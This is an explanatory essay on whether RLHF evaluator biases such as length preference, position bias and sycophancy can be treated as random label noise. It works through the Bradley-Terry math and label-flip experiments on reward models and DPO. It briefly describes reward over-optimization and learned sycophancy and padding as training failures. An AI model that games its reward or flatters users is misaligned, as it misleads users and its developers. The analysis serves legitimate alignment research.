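# When modeling evaluator bias as random noise is good enough, and when it fails

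## What does it mean to treat an evaluator's bias as noise?

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains an AI system on judgments of its outputs instead of a goal that a programmer has written down. An evaluator, who may be a person or another AI model, compares two outputs and picks the better one. A separate reward model learns from many of these choices to score any output, and the AI system is then trained to produce outputs that score highly. Evaluators make mistakes, some of which consistently favor one kind of output, such as longer answers. The standard statistical model of an evaluator treats every mistake as random noise. How much harm this does depends on the bias, how the developer uses the reward model, and what "good enough" means.

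### From one comparison to a trained policy

The method took its modern form in work on video games and simulated robots. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, wanted to train programs on tasks that people can recognize more easily than they can specify, such as a backflip. They showed contractors pairs of video clips, each one to two seconds long, and asked which was better. Contractors took three to five seconds on average to answer. With between half an hour and five hours of these comparisons per task, the programs learned most of the standard tasks in the study without access to the true score.

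*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) describes the same steps for language models. Suppose a user asks whether rice left out overnight is safe to eat, and the model produces two answers. Answer A warns that some bacteria survive cooking and advises throwing the rice away, while answer B says that reheating makes it safe. The evaluator picks A, and the developer stores a preference label recording that A was preferred to B for this question. Some labeling interfaces also ask how much better A is, on a scale of up to eight points, but developers have often reduced this rating to a win or loss before training.

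The label joins the training data of the reward model, which is usually a language model with a small extra layer that outputs a single number. Training adjusts the model until A tends to score above B, and likewise for every other labeled pair. The last step trains the policy, which is the system's behavior expressed as probabilities of answers. The system generates answers to new questions, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement-learning algorithm makes the high-scoring ones more probable. Evaluators see few or none of these answers, so whatever the reward model learned from the labels, including their quirks, now affects text that nobody has judged.

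RLHF is now one of several training stages. Where a program can check an answer, as in much of mathematics, developers increasingly train on the result of that check and use preference labels for qualities that are hard to check, such as tone and style. AI models supply many of these labels, although Lambert reports that leading laboratories still treat their human preference data as a competitive advantage.

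### The Bradley-Terry model

To fit a reward model, a developer needs an assumption about how rewards turn into choices. The usual one is the Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952 that also serves to rank sports teams from the results of their matches:

P(A preferred to B) = σ(β(r(A) − r(B))), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

r(A) and r(B) are the true rewards of the two answers. The logistic (or sigmoid) function σ converts any number into a probability. It turns 0 into 50 percent, large positive numbers into probabilities close to 100 percent, and large negative numbers into probabilities close to 0. The rationality coefficient β sets how noisy the evaluator is. The table gives the probability that the evaluator picks the better answer.

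| Reward difference | β = 0 | β = 1 | β = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 50% | 52.5% | 73.1% |
| 1 | 50% | 73.1% | 99.995% |
| 3 | 50% | 95.3% | practically 100% |

When two answers differ in reward by 1, an evaluator with β = 0 chooses between them at random. An evaluator with β = 1 picks the better answer about 73 times in 100, and one with β = 10 errs about once in 22,000 comparisons. *B-Pref* (2021), a benchmark that simulates imperfect evaluators, uses the same parameter, and its evaluator approaches perfect rationality as β goes to infinity. For any β above zero, errors are more common when the two answers have similar rewards. That is plausible for a person, and such errors do little harm because the chosen answer is almost as good as the other.

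Christiano and colleagues compare the formula to Elo ratings in chess, where a difference in points predicts the chance of a win. Under the formula, the error rate falls to zero as the difference between the options grows, but a real evaluator sometimes gives the wrong answer even when the choice is obvious. Christiano and colleagues therefore assumed a 10 percent chance of a uniformly random reply, which caps the probability of a correct label at 95 percent.

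Fitting means choosing scores that make the recorded labels probable. With β set to 1, the penalty for each pair is −log σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected)). This is 0.31 when the chosen answer scores 1 higher than the rejected one, and 1.31 when it scores 1 lower. As *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a textbook on the theory of deep learning, points out, this is ordinary logistic regression on reward differences. Adding the same amount to every answer's reward doesn't change the penalties. Comparisons alone also can't separate β from the scale of the rewards, because doubling one and halving the other doesn't change any probability, so reward-model code can leave β out.

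The formula uses disagreement among evaluators to measure the difference in quality. Suppose 100 evaluators compare the two rice answers and 73 choose A. The best-fitting difference is log(73/27), or about 1. Because the formula has no other term to account for the split, it yields the same moderate gap in quality whether the 73 were thinking about food poisoning or simply liked the longer answer.

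### Demonstrations and stop commands

People reveal what they want in other ways than by comparing. Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, brought demonstrations, physical corrections, spoken instructions and the off switch under one description. Each is a choice from a set of options by a Boltzmann-rational person, someone who picks better options with exponentially higher probability:

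P(choosing c) = exp(β r(c)) / (the sum of exp(β r(c′)) over all options c′)

With two options, the fraction reduces to the Bradley-Terry model. For a demonstration, the options are all the paths the person could have shown the robot, so the sum includes them all.

A stop command is harder to interpret, because the person has only pressed a button. Jeon and colleagues treat it as a choice between two robot behaviors. Pressing the button stands for the path so far followed by standing still, and leaving the robot alone stands for the path it was about to complete. If a robot is heading for a vase, carrying on might have a reward of −3 and standing still a reward of 0. A person with β = 1 would then press the button with probability σ(3), about 95 percent. Using Bayes' rule, the robot can take a press as strong evidence that carrying on was a bad idea.

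In this wider setting, β can no longer be absorbed into the scale of the rewards, because different kinds of feedback about the same reward can carry different amounts of noise. Demonstrating a task, for example, may be far harder than comparing two attempts at it. *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards* (Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues, 2023) reports that earlier work nonetheless tended to use one fixed value of β for every kind of feedback.

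### Where the bias goes

*Bias Is a Big Problem. But So Is 'Noise'* (Kahneman, Sibony and Sunstein, 2021) uses a bathroom scale to distinguish bias from noise. A scale is biased if it reads too high on average, and noisy if it gives different readings when the same person steps on it several times in a row. Averaging many readings reduces the noise but leaves the bias unchanged.

Psychologists also use "bias" to mean the mechanism in the mind that produces errors, which Kahneman distinguished from the average error in an interview with UBS, the Swiss bank. Kahneman and Sibony observe that if some of a company's recruiters favor men and others favor women, its hiring may be noisy but unbiased overall, because the recruiters' psychological biases cancel out.

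The Bradley-Terry model relies on the same cancellation. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (Sun, Shen and Ton, 2024) derives it by giving each evaluator a fixed bias toward or against each answer, b(A) and b(B). The evaluator prefers A exactly when r(A) + b(A) is greater than r(B) + b(B), which is the same as b(B) − b(A) being smaller than r(A) − r(B). The only randomness is in which evaluator gets the pair. If b(B) − b(A) follows a standard logistic distribution across evaluators, a bell-shaped curve centered on zero, then the probability that it falls below a number z is σ(z). The probability of picking A is therefore σ(r(A) − r(B)), which is the Bradley-Terry model with β = 1. A wider spread in the bias difference gives a smaller β.

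The center of that curve matters more than its shape. Sun and colleagues show that a normal distribution gives the Thurstone model, which is closely related to the formula. But the center must be zero for every pair of answers, whatever their length or tone. If most evaluators share a bias, the center shifts, and no value of β can represent the shift, because the formula gives 50 percent for two answers of equal reward for any β. *How Humans Help LLMs* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes the standard assumption in terms of labeling, as the assumption that each label is a random draw from the preferences of a whole population. According to the paper, researchers have mostly relied on it unconsciously.

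### Anchoring, length and agreement

Three biases are useful test cases, because they differ in how likely they are to cancel.

Anchoring happens when a number or impression that an evaluator encounters first pulls their later judgment toward it. For example, an evaluator might read a forecast of 9 percent inflation, then compare an answer that predicts 8 percent with a better-argued one that predicts 3 percent. An anchored evaluator picks the 8 percent answer because it is closer to 9.

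Length preference is a tendency to rate the longer of two answers higher even when the extra words don't improve the answer. For example, if an evaluator with this bias asks for the capital of Australia and gets "Canberra" from one model and "Canberra" plus a paragraph on the history of the federation from another, it picks the longer answer.

A sycophancy-rewarding evaluator tends to prefer answers that agree with or flatter the user, even when they are less truthful. For example, if a user writes that the Great Wall of China is visible from the Moon, the evaluator might pick an answer that warmly agrees over one that explains it is not.

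Lambert lists wordiness and sycophancy among the known risks of preference data and considers wordiness easier to detect and correct. He says sycophancy reflects human habits that labeling instructions often don't cover.

### Why the noise model persists

Researchers know that evaluators have such habits and mostly keep the noise model anyway. It has a single parameter, which often drops out, and takes one line of code to fit. Because it has the same form for different kinds of feedback, a robot can combine a demonstration, a few comparisons and a press of the off switch by multiplying their probabilities, provided that the signals are independent given the reward. Jeon and colleagues add a more principled defense. Among all descriptions of a person who on average comes within a set distance of the best option, the Boltzmann form has maximum entropy, so it assumes the least beyond that. These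 advantages don't make the model true. *From Approximation to Emergence* calls it "deliberately minimal" and credits its usefulness to the simple penalty, not to how completely it describes preferences.

Lindner and El-Assady (2022), in *Humans are not Boltzmann Distributions*, argue that treating evaluator bias as noise oversimplifies human feedback. The usual model, as Lindner (2023) describes it in a summary with the same title, is a user with fixed preferences and a constant level of noise. Lindner and El-Assady argue that feedback varies with the person, the context and time. A novice may be unable to demonstrate a task but able to judge it quite well. A doctor checking an AI system's advice may take more care than someone using a phone assistant. People's feedback also changes as they learn how the system behaves or lose energy and motivation. The paper is a call for research and contains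 no experiment, so it shows that the noise model is false but doesn't measure how much the model's errors affect learning. Lindner and El-Assady also acknowledge the model's main advantage, which is that simple models of people keep learning tractable, while realistic ones will probably make it harder.

*The Boltzmann Policy Distribution* (2022), which proposes a rival model of human behavior, goes further and concludes that if Boltzmann rationality cannot explain what people do when the reward is known, inferring the correct reward from their behavior will be impossible. But its experiments concern predicting people and working alongside them, and it leaves reward learning to later work. "Impossible" is also too strong unless "correct" means correct in every number, because a reward model can rank answers correctly even if every probability it gives is wrong.

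### What "adequate" can mean

Whether the noise model is adequate depends on the standard, and the same reward model can meet one standard and fail another. The most lenient standard is that the reward model ranks outputs correctly. Sun and colleagues call this order consistency and argue that it is enough for choosing good answers, because any transformation that preserves the order leaves the best answer ranked first. If evaluators are noisier than the developer assumed, the fitted differences between outputs shrink, but their order stays the same.

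Another standard is low regret, where regret is the true reward lost by acting on the inferred reward instead of the true one. If three answers have true rewards of 10, 9.9 and 2, a reward model that swaps the first two has the ranking wrong, but a developer who follows it loses only 0.1. A developer who follows a model that puts the third answer on top loses 8. Counting correctly ordered pairs gives every mistake the same weight, so one reward model can order more pairs correctly than another and still have higher regret.

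The most demanding standard is safety under strong optimization. A reward model may rank ordinary answers well but still give a very high score to a strange answer unlike any that evaluators have compared. A developer who uses the scores only to choose between two drafts may never see such an answer, but training a policy hard against the reward model effectively searches for them. Lambert treats over-optimization as a standing risk of RLHF because the reward is at best a proxy for what people want.

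## Under what conditions does a bias behave like noise?

Suppose answer A is better than answer B by one unit of reward and β is 1. Evaluators who match the Bradley-Terry model then prefer A 73.1 percent of the time. Biased evaluators prefer A at a different rate, so a developer who fits the model to their labels recovers a different reward difference. If the fitted difference is positive but below 1, the bias has acted like noise, because the reward model still ranks A first and gets only the scale wrong. If the difference is negative, the reward model ranks B first.

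### Three evaluators and one pair

A careless evaluator prefers A in 73.1 percent of comparisons but presses the wrong button in a random 20 percent. The evaluator's labels then pick A in 0.8 × 73.1 + 0.2 × 26.9 = 63.9 percent of cases. The reward difference that best fits this share is log(63.9/36.1), or 0.57.

Another evaluator reads carefully but favors the first answer by 0.8 in log-odds. The labeling software randomizes the order. When A comes first, its log-odds rise to 1.8 and it wins 85.8 percent of the time. When A comes second, they fall to 0.2 and it wins 55.0 percent. A's average win rate is 70.4 percent, which gives a fitted difference of 0.87. Even a much stronger preference for the first answer would not put B ahead, because each answer comes first equally often.

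The last evaluator favors longer answers, adding 0.8 to the log-odds for every extra unit of length, say every hundred words. B is two units longer than A, so it gets a bonus of 1.6. The log-odds of choosing A drop from 1 to −0.6, and B, the worse answer, wins 64.6 percent of the time.

| Evaluator | A wins | Fitted reward difference |
|---|---|---|
| Unbiased | 73.1% | 1.00 |
| Flips 20% of labels at random | 63.9% | 0.57 |
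| Favors the first answer, random order | 70.4% | 0.87 |
| Favors length, A is 2 units shorter | 35.4% | −0.60 |

The evaluator who likes length may make no more mistakes overall than the careless one. In another pair, the better answer again leads by 1 but is two units longer, so its log-odds are 2.6 and it wins 93.1 percent of the time. If half of a dataset looks like this pair and half like the original one, 64.3 percent of the labels favor the better answer, slightly more than the careless evaluator achieves. Whether a bias acts as noise therefore depends on where the wrong labels fall, which their overall share can't show.

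### The independence condition

Errors rarely average out within a single pair because, as Sun and colleagues point out, the data for a reward model typically compare each answer only once. They contrast this with a public arena that ranks chatbots by people's votes, where 130 models had more than 1.7 million comparisons in total and each took part in over 26,000 on average.

A reward model averages across different pairs instead, by learning which features winning answers tend to share. A slip of the finger is as likely to favor a short answer as a long one, or a polite answer as a blunt one, so over many pairs it gives no feature an advantage. A standard reward model also can't learn evaluators' preference for the first answer, because it scores each answer separately and has no information about its position on the screen. It can learn a bias toward length, however, because length is visible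 in the text and the labels consistently favor longer answers.

A bias therefore acts as noise when its direction is independent of every feature the reward model can detect. Whether this holds depends on the reward model and the labeling procedure as well as the evaluator. A reward model that could not detect length would fit a difference of 0.59 to the 64.3 percent average, so the preference for length would act as noise for that model. But if the software always puts the newer system's answer second, position is correlated with every feature that distinguishes the newer system's style, and position bias no longer acts as noise. A newer answer that is better by 0.5 then has log-odds of −0.3 of winning and loses 57.4 percent of its comparisons.

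When the condition fails, the result has a simple form. Write f for the favored feature and b for the evaluator's taste for it. The log-odds of preferring A are

r(A) − r(B) + b(f(A) − f(B)) = [r(A) + b·f(A)] − [r(B) + b·f(B)]

This is the Bradley-Terry model again, with r + b·f in place of r, so the reward model learns r + b·f. For the evaluator who likes length, a hundred extra words add 0.8 units to the learned reward. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) analyzes the corresponding case of a preference for agreement. It finds that a systematic bias in the labels produces a bias in the learned reward even with unlimited samples and model capacity.

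Independence between evaluators doesn't remove a bias they share. A thousand evaluators who never meet can all prefer long answers. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, make this point about people who label under strain. Strain acts as noise if it affects judgments independently and around a stable center, but averaging doesn't remove its effect if it persistently pushes judgments one way. In their hypothetical example, evaluators produce a fifth of the labels under strain, which makes them 15 percentage points more likely to choose a validating answer. In an evenly split pair, this raises the validating answer's share from 50 to 53 percent and the fitted reward difference from 0 to about 0.12. Nobody has yet measured the effect in RLHF labeling.

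An average bias of zero isn't sufficient either, because a label records only which answer won, not by how much. Suppose that 80 percent of evaluators lean toward B by 1.5 and the other 20 percent lean toward A by 6. The average bias is zero, but A's true lead is only 1, so the 80 percent all choose B and the fitted difference is log(20/80), or −1.39. The derivation by Sun and colleagues excludes this case because its logistic curve is symmetric around zero.

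*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) gives the general rule for labels affected by "hidden context", which is anything that influences the labels but is missing from the reward model's input. It proves that, with unlimited labels on randomly chosen pairs, a Bradley-Terry fit ranks answers by Borda count, which is an answer's average chance of beating the alternatives. When the hidden context is independent noise of equal spread, the Borda count gives the right order. In the paper's example of harmful hidden context, a college-advice chatbot has mostly well-off customers, most of whom prefer not to read about the Pell Grant, a US aid program for low-income students. The chatbot therefore learns to mention the grant less, which slightly benefits the majority but greatly harms the students who needed the information.

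### Biases that cancel within a comparison

Some biases cancel when developers ask evaluators to compare two answers instead of scoring each one separately. Suppose answer A is better than answer B, but one evaluator scores everything two points too low and another scores everything two points too high. If the harsh evaluator rates A and the lenient one rates B, B will probably get the higher score. If each evaluator compared the answers side by side, both would lean toward A, because a shift that applies equally to both answers doesn't affect the difference between them. A preference for longer answers also cancels when A and B are equally long.

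This is one argument for collecting comparisons instead of ratings. Ji, Wang and colleagues (2023) examined this argument in *Provable Benefits of Policy Learning from Human Preferences in Contextual Bandit Problems*, for programs that choose one action in each situation. They modeled raters who exaggerate, so that a true reward r between 0 and 1 becomes r² on average. This preserves the order of the options but distorts their spacing. The gap between 0.8 and 0.9 grows from 0.1 to 0.17, while the gap between 0.1 and 0.2 shrinks to 0.03. When a standard learning algorithm uses such ratings, the loss can shrink as slowly as one over the fourth root of the number of ratings, so halving it takes 16 times as many. With unbiased comparisons, the guaranteed limit on the loss shrinks as one over the square root of the number of comparisons, so halving that limit takes four times as many.

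That result compares biased ratings with unbiased comparisons. When Ji and colleagues applied the same distortion to both, the advantage of comparisons vanished. In a problem with two options, ratings needed fewer samples than comparisons unless the ratings' random scatter was large. Ji and colleagues infer from the practical success of comparisons that people are probably less biased when they compare. The inference is reasonable, but it isn't a measurement. It also concerns only distortions in how people use a scale, and comparing two answers doesn't remove an evaluator's preference for a feature that only one of them has.

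### Why more labels do not remove a bias

Suppose a developer estimates a reward difference from n independent labels. Each label contributes an estimate that is wrong by b on average and scatters around that average with standard deviation s. The expected squared error of the combined estimate is

b² + s²/n

The noise term s²/n shrinks as the number of labels n grows, but the bias term b² stays constant. With s = 5 and b = 0.25, the two terms are equal at 400 labels.

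| Labels | Noise term | Bias term | Total squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.2500 | 0.0625 | 0.3125 |
| 400 | 0.0625 | 0.0625 | 0.1250 |
| 1,600 | 0.0156 | 0.0625 | 0.0781 |
| 10,000 | 0.0025 | 0.0625 | 0.0650 |

The first 300 extra labels cut the error by more than half, but the last 8,400 cut it by only about a sixth, and more labels can never bring it below 0.0625. An unbiased source with the same scatter reaches that error with 400 labels, so an unlimited supply of the biased labels is only as accurate as 400 unbiased ones. Slightly biased labels may therefore be a good choice for a developer who can afford only 50 careful labels and a bad one for a developer who can afford 5,000.

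*ABC-Align* (Frankel, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) derives the same split for training on labels from an AI judge. When every label comes from the judge, the squared error of the gradient (the direction in which a batch of labels adjusts the model) is the judge's squared bias plus a variance divided by the number of labels. The analysis treats human labels as the truth, so it leaves out any bias that people share with the judge.

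When errors are purely random, experimental results agree with the prediction that more labels help. In *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026), random noise changed 33.6 percent of 300,000 simulated labels, and the trend found with noiseless labels still held, though the fit was slightly looser. The paper suggests that averaging out the noise takes additional samples.

The formula also assumes that the labels are independent. Evaluators who share an employer, schedule and instructions may make the same errors at the same time. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk estimate the resulting loss of information with a standard formula from survey statistics. If 1,000 evaluators work in groups of 200 and the correlation within a group is 0.1, they provide as much information as about 48 independent evaluators. With s = 5 and one label each, the noise term rises from 0.025 to 0.52, while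 the bias term doesn't change. Correlation can also make it harder to classify an error as noise or bias. Quirks vary randomly between labeling companies, but a developer who hires only one company gets the same quirk in every label.

### What maximum likelihood converges to

The usual fitting method, maximum likelihood, chooses the parameter values that make the labels most probable. The classical guarantee that it finds the true values, given enough data, assumes that some setting of the model matches the process that produced the data. White (1982), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Misspecified Models*, showed that without this assumption, under general conditions, the estimate still settles on a well-defined limit, which may or may not be the true value.

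That limit is the model setting with the smallest KL divergence from the real process. KL divergence measures how far one probability distribution is from another. The Stanford lecture notes *MLE under model misspecification* (2016) outline the reason. As data accumulate, the average log-probability that the model assigns to them approaches its expected value. This expected value equals a constant minus the KL divergence, so maximizing it minimizes the divergence.

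Suppose three answers have true rewards of 0, 1 and 2, and the careless evaluator flips 20 percent of the labels at random. The label shares then imply a difference of 0.57 between neighboring answers and 0.99 between the best and the worst. No set of scores can match both, because two steps of 0.57 add up to 1.14. With equal numbers of labels on each pair, maximum likelihood gives steps of 0.52 and a total of 1.04. The estimated differences are roughly half the true ones, but the answers are in the right order.

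The labels from the evaluator who likes length follow a Bradley-Terry model exactly, but with r + b·f as the reward instead of r. The KL divergence therefore falls to zero when the reward model learns the wrong reward. A developer who checks only how well the reward model predicts the labels could find a flaw in the careless evaluator's data, where the damage is mild, but miss the length bias, which leads the model to prefer padding.

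### When the error rate varies from pair to pair

The careless evaluator errs equally often on every pair, which is unrealistic. Pan, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference*, argue that error rates in preference data typically depend on the item, because ambiguous prompts produce more disagreement. They ran Cleanlab, a program that searches for mislabeled data, on five public datasets. It flagged from 1.4 percent of the samples in PKU-SafeRLHF to 47.8 percent in SHP. These figures are rough at best. Cleanlab looks for labels that conflict with a model's predictions, so it can flag honest disagreement and miss a bias that the model has learned.

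Varying error rates are less harmful than they may seem. Menon, van Rooyen and Natarajan (2016), in *Learning from Binary Labels with Instance-Dependent Corruption*, studied labels that flip with a probability q that can differ for every item. If p is the chance that A wins without the extra errors, its chance with them satisfies

(noisy p) − ½ = (1 − 2q)(p − ½)

As long as the flip rate q is below one half, the factor 1 − 2q is positive and A's win rate stays on the same side of 50 percent. For the running pair, a flip rate of 45 percent leaves A winning 52.3 percent of the time, which is still a majority. At 60 percent, A wins only 45.4 percent of the time and the majority label is wrong. Menon and colleagues also show that a classifier's excess error on clean labels is at most 1/(1 − 2q) times its excess error on noisy ones, where q is the highest flip rate of any item. The multiplier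 is 1.7 for a highest rate of 20 percent and 10 for a highest rate of 45 percent.

The result requires q to be the same whichever answer the clean label favors. A bias toward longer answers violates this, because it flips labels that favor the shorter answer but not labels that favor the longer one. On the running pair, it has the same effect as a flip rate of 82 percent. On the pair where the better answer is longer, it raises accuracy from 73.1 to 93.1 percent, which no flip rate can do.

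*Binary Classification with Instance and Label Dependent Label Noise* (Im and Grigas, 2023) studies errors that depend on both the item and its correct label. It proves that, without clean labels or strong assumptions about the data, the worst-case excess error has a floor proportional to the average noise rate. Ordinary training achieves the best possible bound, which is also proportional to the noise rate, so rare errors of this kind do limited damage to accuracy on ordinary pairs. The bound doesn't cover answers unlike those in the training data.

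Even if errors leave each pair's winner unchanged, the model may still rank pairs incorrectly by how clear the preference is. Menon and colleagues construct a case in which flip rates rise with the chance of a positive label. An item that is positive 90 percent of the time drops to 54 percent, while one that is positive 70 percent of the time drops to 56 percent, so their order reverses. The order is preserved if errors concentrate on close calls and errors in the two directions satisfy a further technical condition.

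The guarantee about winners also assumes that the model is flexible enough to make any prediction for any pair. Reward models don't meet this assumption, because they have to give each answer a single score and use it in every comparison. Suppose a third answer, C, has a true reward of 3, while A has 1 and B has 0. C is technical and hard for evaluators to check, so they flip 45 percent of the labels on pairs that include it and none on the pair of A and B.

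| Pair | Better answer wins, noisy labels |
|---|---|
| C against A | 53.8% |
| C against B | 54.5% |
| A against B | 73.1% |

C still wins both of its comparisons, and a model that treated each pair separately would identify every winner. But A's clear win over B counts for more than C's two narrow wins. With equal numbers of labels on each pair, the best-fitting scores are 0.64 for A, 0.49 for C and 0 for B. The reward model therefore ranks A first instead of C, even though every flip rate is below one half and the supply of labels is unlimited.

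Simpler models can do worse. Menon and colleagues show that in a linear model, varying flip rates give extra weight to the items that evaluators label reliably, which can shift the whole fitted model. They also cite Long and Servedio's 2008 result that even a constant flip rate can reduce linear classifiers trained with common loss functions to near-random guessing.

Large neural networks have the capacity to avoid some of these problems, but they can also memorize individual labels. Pan and colleagues warn that standard training pushes a reward model to fit wrong labels along with right ones, especially on items where errors are common. The theorem about flip rates below one half assumes unlimited data, where the majority label for each kind of item is visible. When each pair has only one label, a network that memorizes a wrong label learns the error instead of the majority.

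## How much random label error can a reward model absorb?

In theory, with unlimited data, the better answer still gets most of the labels as long as fewer than half are randomly flipped. Researchers have tested how much error real reward models tolerate by flipping a random share of the labels in existing datasets, training models on them, and testing the models on unaltered labels.

### Accuracy survives while confidence fades

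Shen, Sharma and Qin (2024), in *Towards Data-Centric RLHF*, ran an early version of this test with four public datasets and four language models of 350 million to 7 billion parameters. One dataset was HH-RLHF, Anthropic's collection of conversations in which people chose the more helpful or less harmful of two replies. With 30 percent of the labels reversed, the models kept 79 to 95 percent of their best accuracy. Shen and colleagues concluded that reversing labels hardly affects performance until 30 to 40 percent of them are reversed.

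That conclusion overstates how much label error a reward model can absorb, because guessing is right half the time. Suppose a model's best accuracy is 70 percent, 20 points better than guessing. If it keeps 90 percent of that accuracy, it scores 63 percent and has lost about a third of its advantage over guessing. If it keeps 79 percent, it scores 55 percent and has lost nearly three quarters.

The models' confidence changed more visibly, with the probability they gave to the preferred answer moving toward 50 percent as the flip rate rose. Calibration error, the gap between a model's confidence and how often it is right, improved. For models trained on UltraFeedback, a dataset of AI ratings, it fell from 0.183 to 0.086 with 30 percent of labels flipped. Lower calibration error is a weak sign of quality, because a model can reach zero error by always predicting the average label, as Shen and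 colleagues note.

The pair in which answer A is better by one unit shows why confidence falls first. The last column gives the number of labels needed, compared with unflipped labels, to be equally sure that A is ahead.

| Labels flipped | A wins | Fitted reward difference | Labels needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 73.1% | 1.00 | 1× |
| 10% | 68.5% | 0.78 | 1.7× |
| 20% | 63.9% | 0.57 | 3.3× |
| 30% | 59.2% | 0.37 | 7.7× |
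| 40% | 54.6% | 0.19 | 32× |
| 45% | 52.3% | 0.09 | 127× |

Even the first flipped label shrinks the fitted difference, but A stays ahead throughout. Accuracy depends only on which answer is ahead, so it falls only when there are too few labels to detect the smaller difference. A large dataset with many similar pairs can easily supply 1.7 times as many labels as a model needs, but it can rarely supply 127 times as many.

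### People who do not notice a swapped choice

Random label flips stand in for unreliable evaluators. In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wu (2026) studied both the flips and the evaluators, using a method from psychology experiments on "choice blindness". In the original experiments, people chose between two faces, and the experimenters secretly swapped the chosen face for the other one. Most people didn't notice, and many explained in detail why they had preferred the face they had rejected.

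Wu recruited 50 people through Prolific, an online research platform, and had each compare 20 pairs of replies from HH-RLHF. Immediately after each of four comparisons, Wu showed participants the reply they had rejected, presented it as their choice, and asked them to explain it. Participants noticed 18 of the 200 swaps, or 9 percent. One participant had picked a reply that linked Lucifer's title "morning star" to the planet Venus. When shown the other reply, which wrongly says that Lucifer is a planet, the participant praised it as specific and accurate.

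This doesn't mean that 91 percent of preference labels are wrong, because the swap came after the choice, when an ordinary labeling system would already have stored the correct label. In 69 of the 200 cases, participants wrote a reason that matched their original choice, so they still remembered something about it. The page also showed only one reply, which made a swap harder to catch. Participants agreed with the dataset's existing labels only 56.1 percent of the time, which is a more direct sign that labels are unreliable.

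Wu also told fifteen AI judges, calmly and falsely, that they had picked the other answer. Nine accepted the false claim at most 1.5 percent of the time, and the other six between 4 and 33 percent. Some of the resistant judges relied on their own written reasons. When Wu had the judges choose without giving reasons, DeepSeek-R1's acceptance rate rose from 1.5 to 51.7 percent.

### What flips do to scores

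For the flip experiment, Wu trained two reward models, DeBERTa (86 million parameters) and Gemma-2-2B (2 billion), on 160,800 pairs from HH-RLHF and tested them on 8,552 others. Wu repeated each run with several random seeds. The table shows the loss of accuracy and the Pearson correlation between an answer's score and its length.

| Labels flipped | Accuracy lost, in points | Correlation of score with length |
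|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | 0.16 |
| 10% | 0.9 | 0.22 |
| 20% | 2.5 | 0.22 |
| 30% | 4.5 | 0.29 |
| 50% | 17.4 | 0.15 |

The model trained with 10 percent of labels flipped lost 0.9 points of accuracy, which a developer could easily overlook. It also disagreed with the model trained on unflipped labels on 11.3 percent of test pairs. Together, these figures imply that about 6 percent of pairs went from right to wrong and about 5 percent from wrong to right, so most of the changes canceled out in the accuracy figure.

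The score margin, the average difference between the scores of the preferred and rejected answers, fell much faster than accuracy. DeBERTa's margin halved at a flip rate of about 16 percent and Gemma's at about 33 percent. In an ideal fit to the label frequencies, flipping a quarter of the labels removes at least half of every score difference, so Gemma kept more of its margin than such a fit would. Wu suggests that larger models may be more robust, but two models are too few to tell.

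The flipped labels made the models less confident. At a flip rate of 50 percent, the share of test pairs that a model ranked correctly with high confidence had fallen from 39 percent to almost none, while the share it ranked wrongly with high confidence had not increased.

A model trained with half of its labels reversed at random still tended to score longer answers higher, even though such labels carry no information about which answer is better. The rank correlation between score and length, which ignores the size of the scores, was 0.39. Wu describes the model's scores as ordered by length, but 0.39 is only a moderate correlation. Wu also compares it with 0.16 for the model trained on unflipped labels, but that figure is a Pearson correlation. The Pearson correlation for the model trained on random labels was 0.15, about the same.

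The rise from 0.16 to 0.29 at a flip rate of 30 percent is better evidence, because both figures use the same measure. One possible reason for the rise is that length is easier to learn than quality, so a model trained on noisy labels first learns the dataset's existing lean toward long answers. That can't explain the result at 50 percent, where random flips have erased this lean too. Whatever the cause, random label errors can leave a reward model with systematically biased scores.

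Wu then tested whether it matters which labels are wrong. Reversing the 30 percent of pairs with the smallest margins nearly destroyed the reward signal, while reversing the 30 percent with the largest margins left it mostly intact. This is surprising, because a reversed label should do more harm when one answer is clearly better. The result also seems to conflict with *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part II*, in which Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2024) improved a reward model by reversing the 20 percent of labels with the lowest margins. Until someone explains the difference, Wu's result is weak evidence about which errors matter most.

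Finally, Wu had each reward model choose among up to 64 answers that another model wrote for each of 200 prompts. Each reward model picked the answer it scored highest, and the model trained on unflipped labels then scored the pick. Choosing with the unflipped model raised that final score by 0.335, while choosing with the model trained with half the labels flipped barely raised it. Yet each reward model's own score for its pick kept rising as it had more answers to choose from. Because the model that scored the picks was trained on the original HH-RLHF labels, the test can't reveal errors in those labels.

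### When the labels train a policy

Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains a policy on preference labels without a separate reward model. It raises the probability of preferred answers and lowers the probability of rejected ones, relative to the starting model. Experiments with DPO show how label errors affect the trained policy.

In one setting of *Unbiased Alignment for Large Language Models with Noisy Preferences* (2026), the policy trained on the original labels beat its starting model in 85.4 percent of comparisons. This fell to 80.4 percent with 20 percent of the labels flipped and 69.8 percent with 40 percent flipped. In another setting, the corresponding win rates were 72.2, 64.6 and 56.1 percent. Similarly, in *Geometric-Averaged Preference Optimization for Soft Preference Labels* (2024), raising the flip rate from 10 to 30 percent lowered DPO's win rate on a set of planning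 tasks from 83.0 to 79.6 percent.

Performance falls faster as the rate of flipped labels rises. In *Impact of Preference Noise on the Alignment Performance of Generative Language Models* (2024), ten extra points of noise lowered performance by less than ten points when the noise rate was below 30 percent, but could lower it by 20 to 30 points when the rate was above 40 percent. The number of labels needed to detect a preference rises just as steeply in this range. At 45 percent noise, the trained policy still beat its starting model more often than not.

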